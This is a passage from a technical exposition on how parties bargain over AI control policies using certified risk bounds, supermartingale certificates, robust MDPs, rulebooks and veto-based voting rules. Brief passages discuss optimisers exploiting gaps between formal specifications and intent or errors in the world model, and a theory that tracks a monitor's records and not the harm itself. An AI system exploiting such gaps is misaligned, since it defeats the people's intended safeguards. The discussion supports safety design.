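| Less than some limit between 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | Careful |
| Less than some limit between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 × 10⁻⁷ | Fast |
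| Less than some limit above 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 | None, because the city gains nothing |

Monton's threshold falls in the first row, while Buffon's and Condorcet's both fall in the last.

### Risks of zero and the choice of a floor

The logarithmic score −log₁₀ p is infinite when p is zero. A verifier can sometimes prove that a policy never breaks a requirement in the world model, so the parties need to set a floor on p and treat all risks below it as equal.

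In the electricity example, suppose Q's risk for the operator is zero instead of 10⁻⁵. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, the operator's gain from Q is log₁₀(0.1/10⁻⁶) = 5. R gives the operator 2/5 of this and the hospital 52% of its largest gain, so R's smaller share is 40%. Q's smaller share is the hospital's 30%, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects R. Lowering the floor to 10⁻⁹, with everything else unchanged, raises the operator's gain from Q to 8. R's smaller share falls to 25% while Q's stays at 30%, so the rule selects Q.

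| Floor | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1.2 × 10⁻³ and 10⁻² | P | P |
| Between 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.2 × 10⁻³ | R | R |
| Between 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ and 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Q | R |
| Below 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | Q | Q |

Lowering the floor increases the operator's gain from Q without limit. With the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, it also reduces the operator's share under every other policy.

Regulators already limit the reliability that engineers may claim. Under HSE guidance, engineers may claim no better than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for a high-integrity system that runs continuously, or 10⁻⁵ per hour for a system not designed as a safety system. The assumed probability that a person fails to take the correct action on demand is 0.1, or 0.01 at best.

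Such a limit has to be in the same units as the violation probabilities. If the probabilities for P, Q and R are annual, 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to a floor of about 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects R. With an unconverted floor of 10⁻⁹, the rule would select Q. The British nuclear regulator's "broadly acceptable" level, which Koessler and colleagues give as one in a million per plant-year, is another candidate for the floor and also leads to R. The HSE limit concerns what engineers can credibly claim, as do the limits on proof in the next section, while the nuclear one concerns which risks society tolerates.

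### Log odds and smoother limits

Log odds, log₁₀[(1 − p)/p], are a common alternative to the logarithm of the risk. The two are almost identical for small p, but log odds treat success and failure symmetrically. If the fallback is almost certain to fail, with p at 0.999, a policy that lowers p to 0.9 gains only 0.045 on the ordinary logarithmic scale but 2.05 in log odds. Log odds are infinite at both p = 0 and p = 1, so they need a limit for policies that never fail and for those that are certain to fail.

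A smoother alternative to a floor is to add a small constant ε to every risk and use −log₁₀(p + ε). The score is then finite at zero. It is nearly logarithmic for risks well above ε and nearly linear for risks well below it. Here are the results for the original three policies, with Q's risk for the operator back at 10⁻⁵:

| Scale | Nash product for P | Nash product for R | Nash product for Q | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
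|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 1.08 | 1.14 | **1.31** | R |
| Reliability index | **1.092** | 1.084 | 1.084 | R |
| −log₁₀(p + ε), ε = 10⁻³ | **0.93** | 0.87 | 0.59 | R |
| −log₁₀(p + ε), ε = 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | **1.02** | 0.89 | R |
| −log₁₀(p + ε), ε = 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 1.04 | **1.11** | R |

The Nash rule selects P with the reliability index and Q with log odds, although engineers use both scales to describe the same probabilities. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects R in every row.

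For the party that cares about the logarithm of the time until a catastrophe, ε can also represent the annual probability of a catastrophe from other hazards. The total annual risk is then about p + ε, and the party's expected utility is −log₁₀(p + ε), apart from a constant. Evidence about those other hazards could determine ε. If ε were one in a thousand, lowering p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ would be worth very little to this party.

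## Bargaining over what a verifier can certify

So far, we have assumed that the hospital and the operator know the true violation probability of every policy. In practice they would know only certified bounds, which can differ from the real risks for three reasons. The proof may be loose, making the bound higher than the risk in the world model. The model's probabilities may be uncertain. And something may happen that the model leaves out.

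### How a certificate bounds a risk

For a small model with known probabilities, engineers can compute a policy's risk exactly. For a neural network that controls a continuous system, they often look for a *supermartingale certificate* instead. This is a function V that gives every state a number of zero or more. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, build on a rule with two conditions:

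- In every safe state s, the expected value of V one step later is at most V(s).
- In every unsafe state, V is at least 1.

The probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most V(start). If we freeze V when the system first becomes unsafe, its expected value stays at or below V(start), because V doesn't rise on average. V is never negative and is at least 1 when the system becomes unsafe, so its expected value is also at least the probability that the system has become unsafe.

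Suppose the operator's line overloads when its spare capacity, measured in blocks, reaches zero. Under policy P the line starts with two spare blocks. Each hour it loses a block with probability 1/101 and otherwise gains one. Let V(k) = 0.1ᵏ for k spare blocks. One hour later, its expected value is

(100/101) × 0.1ᵏ⁺¹ + (1/101) × 0.1ᵏ⁻¹ = (20/101) × 0.1ᵏ

This is less than V(k), and V(0) = 1, so both conditions hold. The risk of an overload is at most V(2) = 0.01.

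The function V(k) = 0.01ᵏ also meets both conditions, because its expected value stays the same from hour to hour. It gives a bound of 0.0001, which is the true risk. Both proofs are correct, but a verifier that finds only the first one reports a bound a hundred times higher than the true risk.

Slack of this kind comes from the search for V. Abate and colleagues prove that for a large class of requirements, certificates can come arbitrarily close to the true probability, and can match it exactly if the system has finitely many states. But a computer has to search within some family of functions, such as polynomials of a fixed degree. A larger family gives tighter bounds but takes more computation. A second certificate, for the opposite requirement, bounds the probability from the other side. In one of their examples, such a pair places the probability of satisfying the requirement between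 0.80 and 0.83, and a better pair narrows the range to between 0.80 and 0.81.

### What current methods can prove

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network as V to prove that a controller reaches a goal without entering unsafe states. In this version, a 99.9999% guarantee requires V to rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million in the unsafe states. The verifier checks V on a grid and uses an upper bound on its steepness to cover the points in between, so a steep V needs a very fine grid. Taking the logarithm of V reduces this rise to about 13.8. The table shows average times, with each run limited to 30 minutes.

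| System and method | 80% guarantee | 99.99% guarantee | 99.9999% guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple linear system, earlier method | 88 s | not reliable | not reliable |
| Simple linear system, new method | 47 s | 51 s | 42 s |
| Pendulum, new method | 77 s | 107 s | 137 s |
| Robot with three state variables, new method | 292 s | 400 s | not reliable |

With four state variables, the new method reached 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. The smallest risk engineers can certify therefore depends on how complicated the system is as well as how dangerous it is. If they can certify one policy to 10⁻⁶ and another only to 10⁻⁴, the two differ by two points on the logarithmic scale, even if their true risks are equal.

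The search for a proof also affects which policies are produced. When the verifier finds a state that breaks a condition, Badings and colleagues' program adjusts both the controller and the certificate. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) also trains the two together, so that the certificate's conditions guide the controller. Policies that are hard to certify may therefore never become options in the bargaining.

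### How slack changes the choice

Suppose P's true risk for the operator is 0.0001, as in the line example, but the verifier has certified only 0.01. The other figures for P, R and Q are exact, and so is the fallback's risk of 0.1 for each party.

| Operator's risk under P | Nash, linear scale | Kalai–Smorodinsky, linear scale | Nash, logarithmic scale | Kalai–Smorodinsky, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
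| Certified bound, 0.01 | P | P | Q | R |
| True value, 0.0001 | P | P | P | P |

The slack lowers the operator's gain from P by about a tenth on the linear scale, from 0.0999 to 0.09, and by two thirds on the logarithmic scale, from 3 to 1. P's Nash product on the logarithmic scale also falls from 3 to 1, which is below Q's 1.204.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks R here, but both parties would want to replace it with P, which has lower true risks for the hospital (0.01 against 0.03) and the operator (0.0001 against 0.001). When the rule uses true risks, it always picks a Pareto-optimal policy.

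If every bound, including the fallback's, is too high by the same factor k, the slack has no effect on the logarithmic scale, since

log(k·p_f / k·p) = log(p_f / p)

where p_f is the fallback's risk. On the linear scale, the common factor only changes the unit. But such uniform slack is unlikely. The fallback's risk may come from operating records, while the policies' bounds come from proofs. If the bounds for P, R and Q were all 1.5 times the risks in the original example, and the fallback's risk were exact, the logarithmic Nash products would be 0.68, 0.63 and 0.48. The rule would select P instead of Q, although the slack is the same for all three policies.

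A bargain over bounds can therefore favor systems that are easier to prove safe over systems that are safer. This is partly reasonable, because a party has little reason to trust safety that nobody has demonstrated, and developers would be tempted to overstate it. But a certified bound only limits how high the risk can be, so a party that maximizes expected utility would use its best estimate of the risk, given the bound and whatever it knows about how loose such proofs tend to be.

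### Models with uncertain probabilities

An *interval Markov decision process* gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. It belongs to the wider class of robust Markov decision processes, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe as games between an agent that picks actions and an adversary, "nature", that picks probabilities from an allowed set. For a fixed policy, the worst-case violation probability v(s) from state s satisfies

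v(s) = maximum over allowed h of Σ_s′ h(s′) · v(s′)

where h gives the probabilities of the next states. If a storm comes with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and cuts off the hospital with a probability between 0.05 and 0.1, the hospital's risk is between 0.005 and 0.02. The verifier certifies 0.02.

Ranges can also add slack if they ignore links between probabilities. Suppose the hospital loses power only if two independent lines both fail, one with probability x and the other with probability 0.3 − x, where x is between 0.1 and 0.2. The highest possible probability of losing power is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, at x = 0.15. An interval model gives 0.04 because it lets both probabilities be 0.2 at once.

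The method in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) can keep such links. It treats the unknown parameter as part of the state and searches for one certificate that holds for every parameter value in a region. It also handles infinitely many states. But the controllers it constructs may depend on the parameter, so the guarantees assume that someone can measure the parameter.

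Worst-case scores also favour options that people know more about. *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two actions. One earns a reward of 3 and reaches its target with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. The other earns 1 and reaches it with a probability between 2/5 and 3/5. Both ranges are centred on 1/2, but a controller that has to guarantee a probability of at least 2/5 must take the second action and give up two-thirds of the reward.

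### When each party has its own worst case

Hahn and colleagues require a policy to meet every requirement under every choice by nature, which means that each requirement faces its own worst case. In a bargain, this can combine scores that could never occur together. Suppose there are two possible world models and two new policies, M and N:

| Policy | Risks if storms are the main hazard (hospital, operator) | Risks if heatwaves are the main hazard (hospital, operator) | Each party's worst case |
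|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.05, 0.001 | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| N | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.04 | **0.04, 0.04** |

N has the better worst case for both parties, so both bargaining rules select it on any of the usual scales. But if the parties agreed on any probability between 21% and 74% for the storm model, both would prefer M.

Adding up the parties' scores before finding the worst case gives yet another answer. M's total risk is highest in the heatwave model, at 0.06, although its two worst-case risks add up to 0.10. The worst case of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the worst cases only if a single model is worst for every requirement, though Hahn and colleagues state the equality without this condition.

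Lotteries cannot improve the best value in an ordinary Markov decision process with one objective (*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, 2026), but they can improve the worst case when the model is uncertain, even for a single party. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example where one action leads to a good state with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. If p could be anything from 0 to 1, neither action guarantees any chance of reaching the good state, but a coin toss between them reaches it with probability 1/2 whatever p is.

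The same can happen with the hospital's supply. Suppose storms have weakened either the eastern or the western line, and nobody knows how likely each case is.

| Policy | Hospital's risk if the eastern line is weak | Hospital's risk if the western line is weak | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the eastern line | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Use the western line | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Toss a coin | 0.03 | 0.03 | **0.03** |

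The hospital is indifferent between the two lines but prefers the coin toss to either, which violates Independence. Its preferences fit *maxmin expected utility*, a theory that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. In that theory, a decision-maker ranks each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of probability distributions. Independence holds only for mixtures with options whose utility is certain. Mixing two equally good options never makes the decision-maker worse off, and may help.

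A bargaining solver must therefore calculate the worst case of the whole lottery. Averaging the worst cases of the separate policies would give 0.05 here and hide the benefit. On the linear scale, finding the Nash solution is still a convex program, because a lottery's guaranteed satisfaction probability is never below the average of its policies' guarantees.

The benefit of the coin toss depends on whether nature sees the agent's latest action before choosing the probabilities. Suilen and colleagues point out that this order can affect the best policy and its value. A storm doesn't respond to the coin toss, but a saboteur who learns which line the hospital uses can attack that one, which brings the worst case back to 0.05.

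Policies can also have the same worst-case score but perform differently under milder conditions. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) break such ties in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* by also requiring the best possible return when the probabilities are not fully adversarial. They prove that such a policy always exists and takes little extra computation to find.

### Bounds from plausible theories

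In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive the set of models from data. Their system gives each model of the world a prior probability and updates it as observations arrive. It ranks the models from most to least probable, and keeps a model if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. The bound on harm is the highest probability of harm under any model it keeps.

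Suppose three theories of the operator's risk under some policy have these probabilities:

| Theory | Probability | Risk of an overload | Share of combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.001 | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.01 | 33% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.2 | 10% |

With α at 20%, the system drops theory 3 and the bound is 0.01. With α at 5%, it keeps all three theories and the bound is 0.2. This bound is higher than the fallback's risk of 0.1, so the operator would refuse the policy. The average risk over the theories is about 0.024.

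Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The observations need not be independent, but the true theory must be on the list, and with many theories α has to be tiny. In their experiment, an agent chose among ten slot-machine arms, and the machine exploded if a reward was too high. There were 1,024 initially equally likely reward rules, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

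Over 10,000 episodes, a very small α made the system reject almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. An α close to 1 led to frequent explosions. The paper leaves open, among other problems, how to limit such overcaution. In a bargain, overcaution would most disadvantage new kinds of policy, because there is little data on them to rule out theories that predict harm.

### Risks outside the model

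None of these bounds covers events that are missing from every model. The factor (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε limits the chance of a model error at each of n steps, can be extended to a proof that allows a risk of c:

real risk ≤ c + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

For a controller that acts once an hour for a year, n is 8,760. An ε of one in a million then adds about 0.0087 to every certified bound. That hardly affects the hospital's bound of 0.05 under Q, but it raises the operator's bound from 0.00001 to about 0.0087. The next table uses the original risks as certified bounds and keeps the fallback at 0.1 because that figure comes from operating records.

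| Model error per hour | Logarithmic Nash product for P | For R | For Q | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.05 | **1.20** | R |
| One in 100 million | 0.99 | **1.02** | 0.90 | R |
| One in a million | **0.53** | 0.42 | 0.24 | P |

The Nash rule can thus select any of the three policies, depending on a number that no certificate provides. The operator has reason to argue that the model is nearly perfect, and the hospital has reason to doubt it.

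Data may not reveal the error either. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when the monitoring system records harm. Both fit the data equally well until the monitor fails, after which the second theory fits better even though it is wrong.

### Bounds on the fallback

A party's gain also depends on the fallback's risk, so to guarantee a gain, the parties need an upper bound on the policy's risk and a lower bound on the fallback's.

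Suppose the hospital knows only that its old controller's risk is between 0.04 and 0.2, while the operator's fallback risk is still 0.1. The logarithmic Nash products are:

| Hospital's fallback risk | P | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | **0.60** | 0.25 | excluded, because the hospital would lose |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 1.65 | **2.41** |

The choice switches from P to Q when the fallback's risk reaches about 0.0855. On the linear scale, the rule selects P at both ends of the range. If the parties agree to use the lower end, as a cautious rule would, the hospital gets its favourite policy and then has little reason to measure how bad the old controller is.

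Separate bounds can also hide an improvement. Suppose the fallback's risk is 0.04 and the new policy's is 0.01 in a mild year, and they are 0.2 and 0.05 in a severe year. The lowest fallback risk minus the highest policy risk is −0.01, so the separate bounds guarantee no gain, even though the policy lowers the risk by at least 0.03 in either kind of year. A verifier should therefore bound the difference within each model. This is especially important if the fallback relies on human operators and the model allows for every way they might behave, because the lower bound on the fallback's risk may then be close to zero, and no policy could guarantee a gain over that bound.

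### Who pays for a tighter proof

In the line example, the proof that would change the outcome concerns the operator's risk under P. The operator has no reason to pay for it, because with the loose bound the logarithmic Nash rule selects Q, which gives the operator a risk of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001. The hospital would benefit from the proof, because its risk would fall from 0.05 to 0.01. It should be willing to fund a study of the operator's lines, but the operator holds the data and may prefer not to share it.

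Verification costs also affect bargaining. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees for even fairly simple properties of software currently take a great deal of specialised labour. They hope AI systems confined to working with a theorem prover can do much of this work. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one and can be done by a program of a few hundred lines. A poorer party can therefore make sure nobody cheats, but it may not be able to afford a tight proof for the policy it prefers. Unless the parties share a verification budget, the richer one can improve its position by choosing which proofs to pay for.

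The parties can calculate the outcome across the whole range of risks that the proofs allow, and tighten the bounds only where the outcome changes within that range. The logarithmic Nash rule selects P once P's certified risk for the operator is below 0.00625. The function V(k) = 0.07ᵏ proves a bound of 0.0049, so the parties don't need to find the exact certificate.

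## Keeping requirements as constraints, and rules that use only rankings

The exact value of a certified bound matters much less if the parties use it only to check a limit. If the operator's limit is 0.006, a certified bound of 0.01 excludes P, a bound of 0.0049 readmits it, and tightening the bound further makes no difference. The parties can then leave risk out of their scores, discard every policy that breaks a limit, and bargain over the benefits of the rest.

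### Filter first, then bargain

Suppose P, R and Q also save both parties money compared with the fallback, and these savings are the parties' utilities. The hospital's limit is 0.035 and the operator accepts 0.01, so P and R pass, but Q fails because its risk of 0.05 exceeds the hospital's limit.

| Policy | Savings in £ million (hospital, operator) | Product | Smaller share, with Q on the list | Smaller share, without Q |
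|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 4 | **24** | 40% | **80%** |
| R | 3, 5 | 15 | **50%** | 50% |
| Q | 1, 10 | 10 | 17% | – |

The Nash rule selects P with or without Q, because a policy with the largest product on a list also has the largest product on any shorter list that contains it, as long as the fallback stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule never selects Q, but it selects R when Q is on the list and P when Q is not. Removing Q lowers the operator's best case from 10 to 5, which raises the share of that best case the operator gets under P from 40% to 80%.

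Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the hospital can therefore gain by tightening its limit just enough to exclude a policy that would have lost anyway. Lowering the limit from 0.05 to 0.035 doubles its savings and cuts its outage risk from 0.03 to 0.01. Under the Nash rule, a party can't gain by excluding a losing policy, but it can gain by excluding the winning one. If the operator lowers its limit from 0.01 to 0.006, it excludes P and saves 5 under R instead of 4 under P.

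Filtering treats all risks below the limit the same. A hospital that cares whether its risk is 0.01 or 0.03 has to count the difference as a benefit, which again requires encoding risk as utility.

### Requirements that a system can satisfy completely

Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason for withholding that credit. A specification that a system can satisfy completely relieves "optimisation pressure", whereas an unbounded score always rewards further search. They also argue that formal specifications of complex tasks tend to leave a gap between what people wrote and what they meant. A longer search is more likely to find policies that exploit this gap or errors in the world model.

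Suppose one policy has an outage risk of 0.001 both in the model and in reality. Another relies on a backup line whose possible failure is missing from the model, so its risk is 10⁻⁷ in the model but 0.05 in reality. If the limit is 0.01, both policies pass in the model, so the requirement does not favour the second. On the logarithmic scale, the second scores four points higher, and a policy with a modelled risk of 10⁻⁸ would score higher still.

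A bounded score does not always remove the incentive to keep raising it. The satisfaction probability reaches its maximum of 1 only for a policy with no risk, so a maximiser always has a little more to gain. A limit removes this incentive at a level that real policies can reach.

With the requirement kept as a constraint, the system still optimizes the benefits, so if riskier policies save more money, it pushes the risk up to the limit. The hospital's best lottery between S and T, for example, used exactly the permitted risk of 0.0004. Whoever sets a limit should therefore expect the system to run close to it and leave a margin for errors in the model. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), regulatory documents such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require a safety margin, but frontier AI companies often fail to include one.

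The same paper finds that methods for judging a system's total risk remain underdeveloped. Meeting a separate limit for each requirement does not show that the total risk is acceptable. A policy that just meets a 1% limit on the chance of breaking each of twenty requirements could have up to a 20% chance of breaking at least one.

### When no policy passes

If the hospital's limit is 0.02 and the operator's is 0.006, P fails the operator's test, and R and Q fail the hospital's. The parties then get the fallback, although both would prefer any of the three policies. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* studies procedures that either find an option everyone accepts or certify that none exists. With such a certificate, the parties can stop searching the list, but somebody must then design a new policy or relax a limit.

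When requirements are kept as constraints, the parties disagree about limits instead of scores. Suppose five parties propose limits of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 on the same risk. Enforcing all five means enforcing 0.001, so a single party can rule out every option by proposing a strict enough limit. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* recommends the median, which is 0.01 here. The strictest party cannot lower it by claiming that it needs zero, but two of the five parties have to accept a limit looser than their own. The paper also suggests choosing the few metrics that should have limits with a voting method that represents different groups fairly, and authorising each use of a system separately.

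*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to report what they constrain, who defines the constraint and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. This information is essential in bargaining because the constraints can decide the outcome before bargaining starts.

### Priority orderings

When no policy meets every requirement, a system can break the less important ones. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a method, which nuTonomy used for its self-driving cars. A *rule* gives each outcome a violation score of zero or more, and a *rulebook* puts the rules in order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

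The method does not treat any outcome as infeasible, because a car with only bad options must still take the least bad one. Rules therefore work best when they measure how large a violation is, such as the time spent above the speed limit. Two rules can share a rank or be incomparable. If every rule has its own place in a single ranking from most to least important, outcomes are ordered lexicographically, which means each rule only breaks ties left by the rules above it.

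A strict lexicographic order works badly when the top rule never produces an exact tie, because the lower rules then have no effect. Violation probabilities almost never tie. If the hospital's risk comes first, a policy with a risk of 0.009999 beats P, whose risk is 0.01, even if the first policy overloads the operator's lines every other year.

Ignoring small differences seems an obvious remedy, but it can create cycles. Suppose differences of less than 0.01 in the hospital's risk do not count, and three policies have these risks for the hospital and the operator:

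- A: 0.010 and 0.03
- B: 0.018 and 0.02
- C: 0.026 and 0.01

B beats A and C beats B on the operator's risk, but A beats C on the hospital's.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, gives each rule a fixed limit and counts only the excess, max(0, risk − limit). Policies within the limit tie, so the lower rules have a say, and the paper proves that no cycles can occur. Applied to the limits that no policy met, this gives:

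| Option | Hospital's excess (limit 0.02) | Operator's excess (limit 0.006) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.004 |
| R | 0.01 | 0 |
| Q | 0.03 | 0 |
| Fallback | 0.08 | 0.094 |

P wins if the hospital's limit has priority, and R wins if the operator's does. If the limits have equal rank, Q and the fallback are eliminated, but P and R are incomparable. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to merge equally ranked rules into a weighted sum, which would decide between P and R but requires penalty weights. A priority order may be easy to justify when one party has several requirements, but between parties it decides whose requirement gives way, which is what they were bargaining about.

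Limits and risk measures can also decide the outcome when everyone agrees on the priorities. In one of Wongpiromsarn's examples, a car approaches pedestrians on a pavement. The top rule is to avoid hitting them, followed by staying in lane, then traffic flow and passenger comfort.

| Manoeuvre | Probability of a collision | Squared speed at impact | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 225 | none |
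| Slow down gently | 0.01 | 175 | some delay |
| Brake hard | 0 | – | delay and discomfort |
| Move over by 1 metre | 0 | – | leaves its lane |

Slowing down gently makes a collision ten times as likely, because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross. If the top rule allows a collision probability of 0.001, the car keeps its speed. If it allows less, the car moves over when the lane rule allows a deviation of 1 metre, and brakes hard otherwise. If the top rule instead caps the worst-case squared speed at 200 and the lane rule allows no deviation, the car slows down gently.

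*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents an algorithm for such problems. At each priority level, it keeps only the remaining policies that meet the limit or, if none do, those with the lowest risk. Minimising risk brings back the problem of relying on exact ties, since usually only one policy has the lowest risk and the lower-priority rules then have no effect on the choice.

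### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

If many parties can each veto any policy, often none will survive. A majority vote avoids this but can ignore minorities. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for rules between these two in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, part of the ARIA-funded project that Brill leads. Each party ranks the options and draws a line between those it accepts and those it rejects. The rule is another kind of filter, which returns a set of options that have society's consent. If the set isn't empty, a later decision picks one option from it.

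The simplest version accepts every option that at least a fraction α of the parties approve. Dong and colleagues prove that these threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option independently of the others, treat all parties alike, treat equivalent options alike and never penalise an option for gaining approval. But the approval count can be the same whether the objections are mild and scattered or come from a group that considers the option one of the worst on the list.

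Their *Disapproval Veto Core* gives groups a veto in proportion to their size. With n parties, a group S blocks option c if no member approves c and

(share of options that every member of S strictly prefers to c) > 1 − |S|/n

Three parties out of ten can block an option c if more than 70% of the options on the list are ones that all three prefer to c. It is as if each party could exclude 10% of the list. Together, the three could exclude up to 30%, which is enough to remove c and every other option that they don't all prefer to c.

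The *Approval-Weighted Veto Core* replaces n with the number of parties that approve c, so less popular options are easier to block. An option that nobody approves is out automatically. Here are both rules with the original limits of 0.035 for the hospital and 0.006 for the operator:

| Option | Approved by | Options that a rejecting party prefers | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
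|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | hospital | Q and R (50%) | in | out |
| R | both | – | in | in |
| Q | operator | P and R (50%) | in | out |
| Fallback | nobody | P, R and Q (75%) | out | out |

Each party is half of the electorate, so under the first rule it can block an option only if it prefers more than 50% of the list to that option. Under the second rule, the operator can block P because 1/1 is greater than 1 − 0.5. If the limits were 0.02 and 0.006, which no policy met, the first rule would still accept P, R and Q, but the second would accept nothing.

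The Disapproval Veto Core is never empty, but it can contain an option that nobody approves. Every option in the Approval-Weighted Veto Core has the approval of at least half the parties. Under this second rule, any group of s of the n parties, where s is at most n/2, can always keep out a fraction s/(n − s) of the options. With ten parties, one party can keep out 11% of the options, compared with 10% under the Disapproval Veto Core, and three parties can keep out 43%, compared with 30%.

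Doubling every party's budget under the first rule would also secure majority support, but one party out of ten could then block 20% of the options. An option could also gain consent because another party that rejects it joins the vote. Dong and colleagues checked their data for this by removing parties that rejected an accepted option. In 56 of 60 elections about kidney patients, some accepted option would have been blocked if some of its opponents had stayed away.

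Tests of the rules used five datasets: people's judgements of AI answers to ethical prompts, computer-generated preferences, surveys from political elections, views on who should receive a kidney, and moral preferences about self-driving cars among people from 137 countries. The table shows the number of elections in which a rule accepted at least one option of the stated kind.

| Dataset | Elections | Majority threshold accepts an option that a minority could block under the Disapproval Veto Core | Disapproval Veto Core accepts an option with less than half the approvals |
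|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Generated preferences | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney patients | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Self-driving cars | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core had neither problem in any election, as its definition guarantees. The other two rules often failed on realistic data. In the political elections, typically only 4% of voters approved of the least popular option that the Disapproval Veto Core accepted.

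One weakness of the Approval-Weighted Veto Core is that it can accept options that somebody rejected. It did so in 132 of the 175 elections about AI answers in which everyone approved at least one answer. Dong and colleagues remove such options with a second filter based on majority comparisons between pairs of options. Their analysis assumes that the parties report honestly.

Both veto rules also depend on which options are on the list. If someone adds an exact copy of P under another name, the hospital prefers three of the five options (60%) to Q, so it can now block Q under the Disapproval Veto Core, although no new policy has become available.

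### Ranking policies by volume

When engineers can write out the world model as an MDP, there are infinitely many policies, so a policy's rank cannot be found by counting. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use volume instead. Every policy corresponds to a point in the polytope of occupancy measures, which record how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state. A party's rank for a policy is the fraction of the polytope's volume made up of policies the party likes no better. Changing the party's score in a way that preserves its order of policies does not change this fraction.

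Voting rules then work here too. Borda count adds up the parties' ranks. Approval voting counts the parties whose rank reaches some level, such as 0.9. In a version of the veto core, the parties take turns cutting off their least favourite part of the polytope, each removing about 1/n of the original volume. Quantile fairness maximises the lowest rank.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy gives every party a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37%, however many parties there are. The proof uses the polytope's centroid, or centre of mass. Any plane through the centroid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so for each party, at least 1/e of all policies are no better than the centroid. The centroid doesn't depend on the parties' preferences, so a search that uses them can often do better. The search tries a rank q, computes the score each party needs to reach q, and uses a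 linear program to check whether one policy gives every party the score it needs.

In the storm example, the controller reroutes power with probability x. The hospital prefers a higher x and the operator a lower one, so their ranks are x and 1 − x. Quantile fairness selects x = 1/2, compared with 1/6 for the Nash solution and 4/15 for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Every x ties under Borda count, because the two ranks always add up to 1. Shapley's impossibility theorem does not apply here because it concerns rules that use only the attainable scores, and volume also depends on the set of policies behind those scores.

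That dependence is hard to justify. If engineers add a third action with exactly the same effects as waiting, the polytope becomes a triangle, and most randomly drawn policies reroute less than half the time. The hospital's rank becomes 1 − (1 − x)² and the operator's becomes (1 − x)². They are equal at x ≈ 0.29, so the redundant action cuts the probability of rerouting from 50% to 29%. Adding the action would not change the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

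Filtering also changes the volumes. With the original two actions, policies with x above 2/3 leave the operator worse off than under the fallback. If the parties discard those policies first, quantile fairness selects x = 1/3 instead of 1/2.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. The parties cared about different warehouses, and their penalties for incidents had different scales. The table shows the Gini index of the parties' returns, after each party's returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An index of 0 means perfect equality.

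| Rule | Five parties, one warehouse each | Ten parties, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Quantile fairness | **0.02** | **0.06** |

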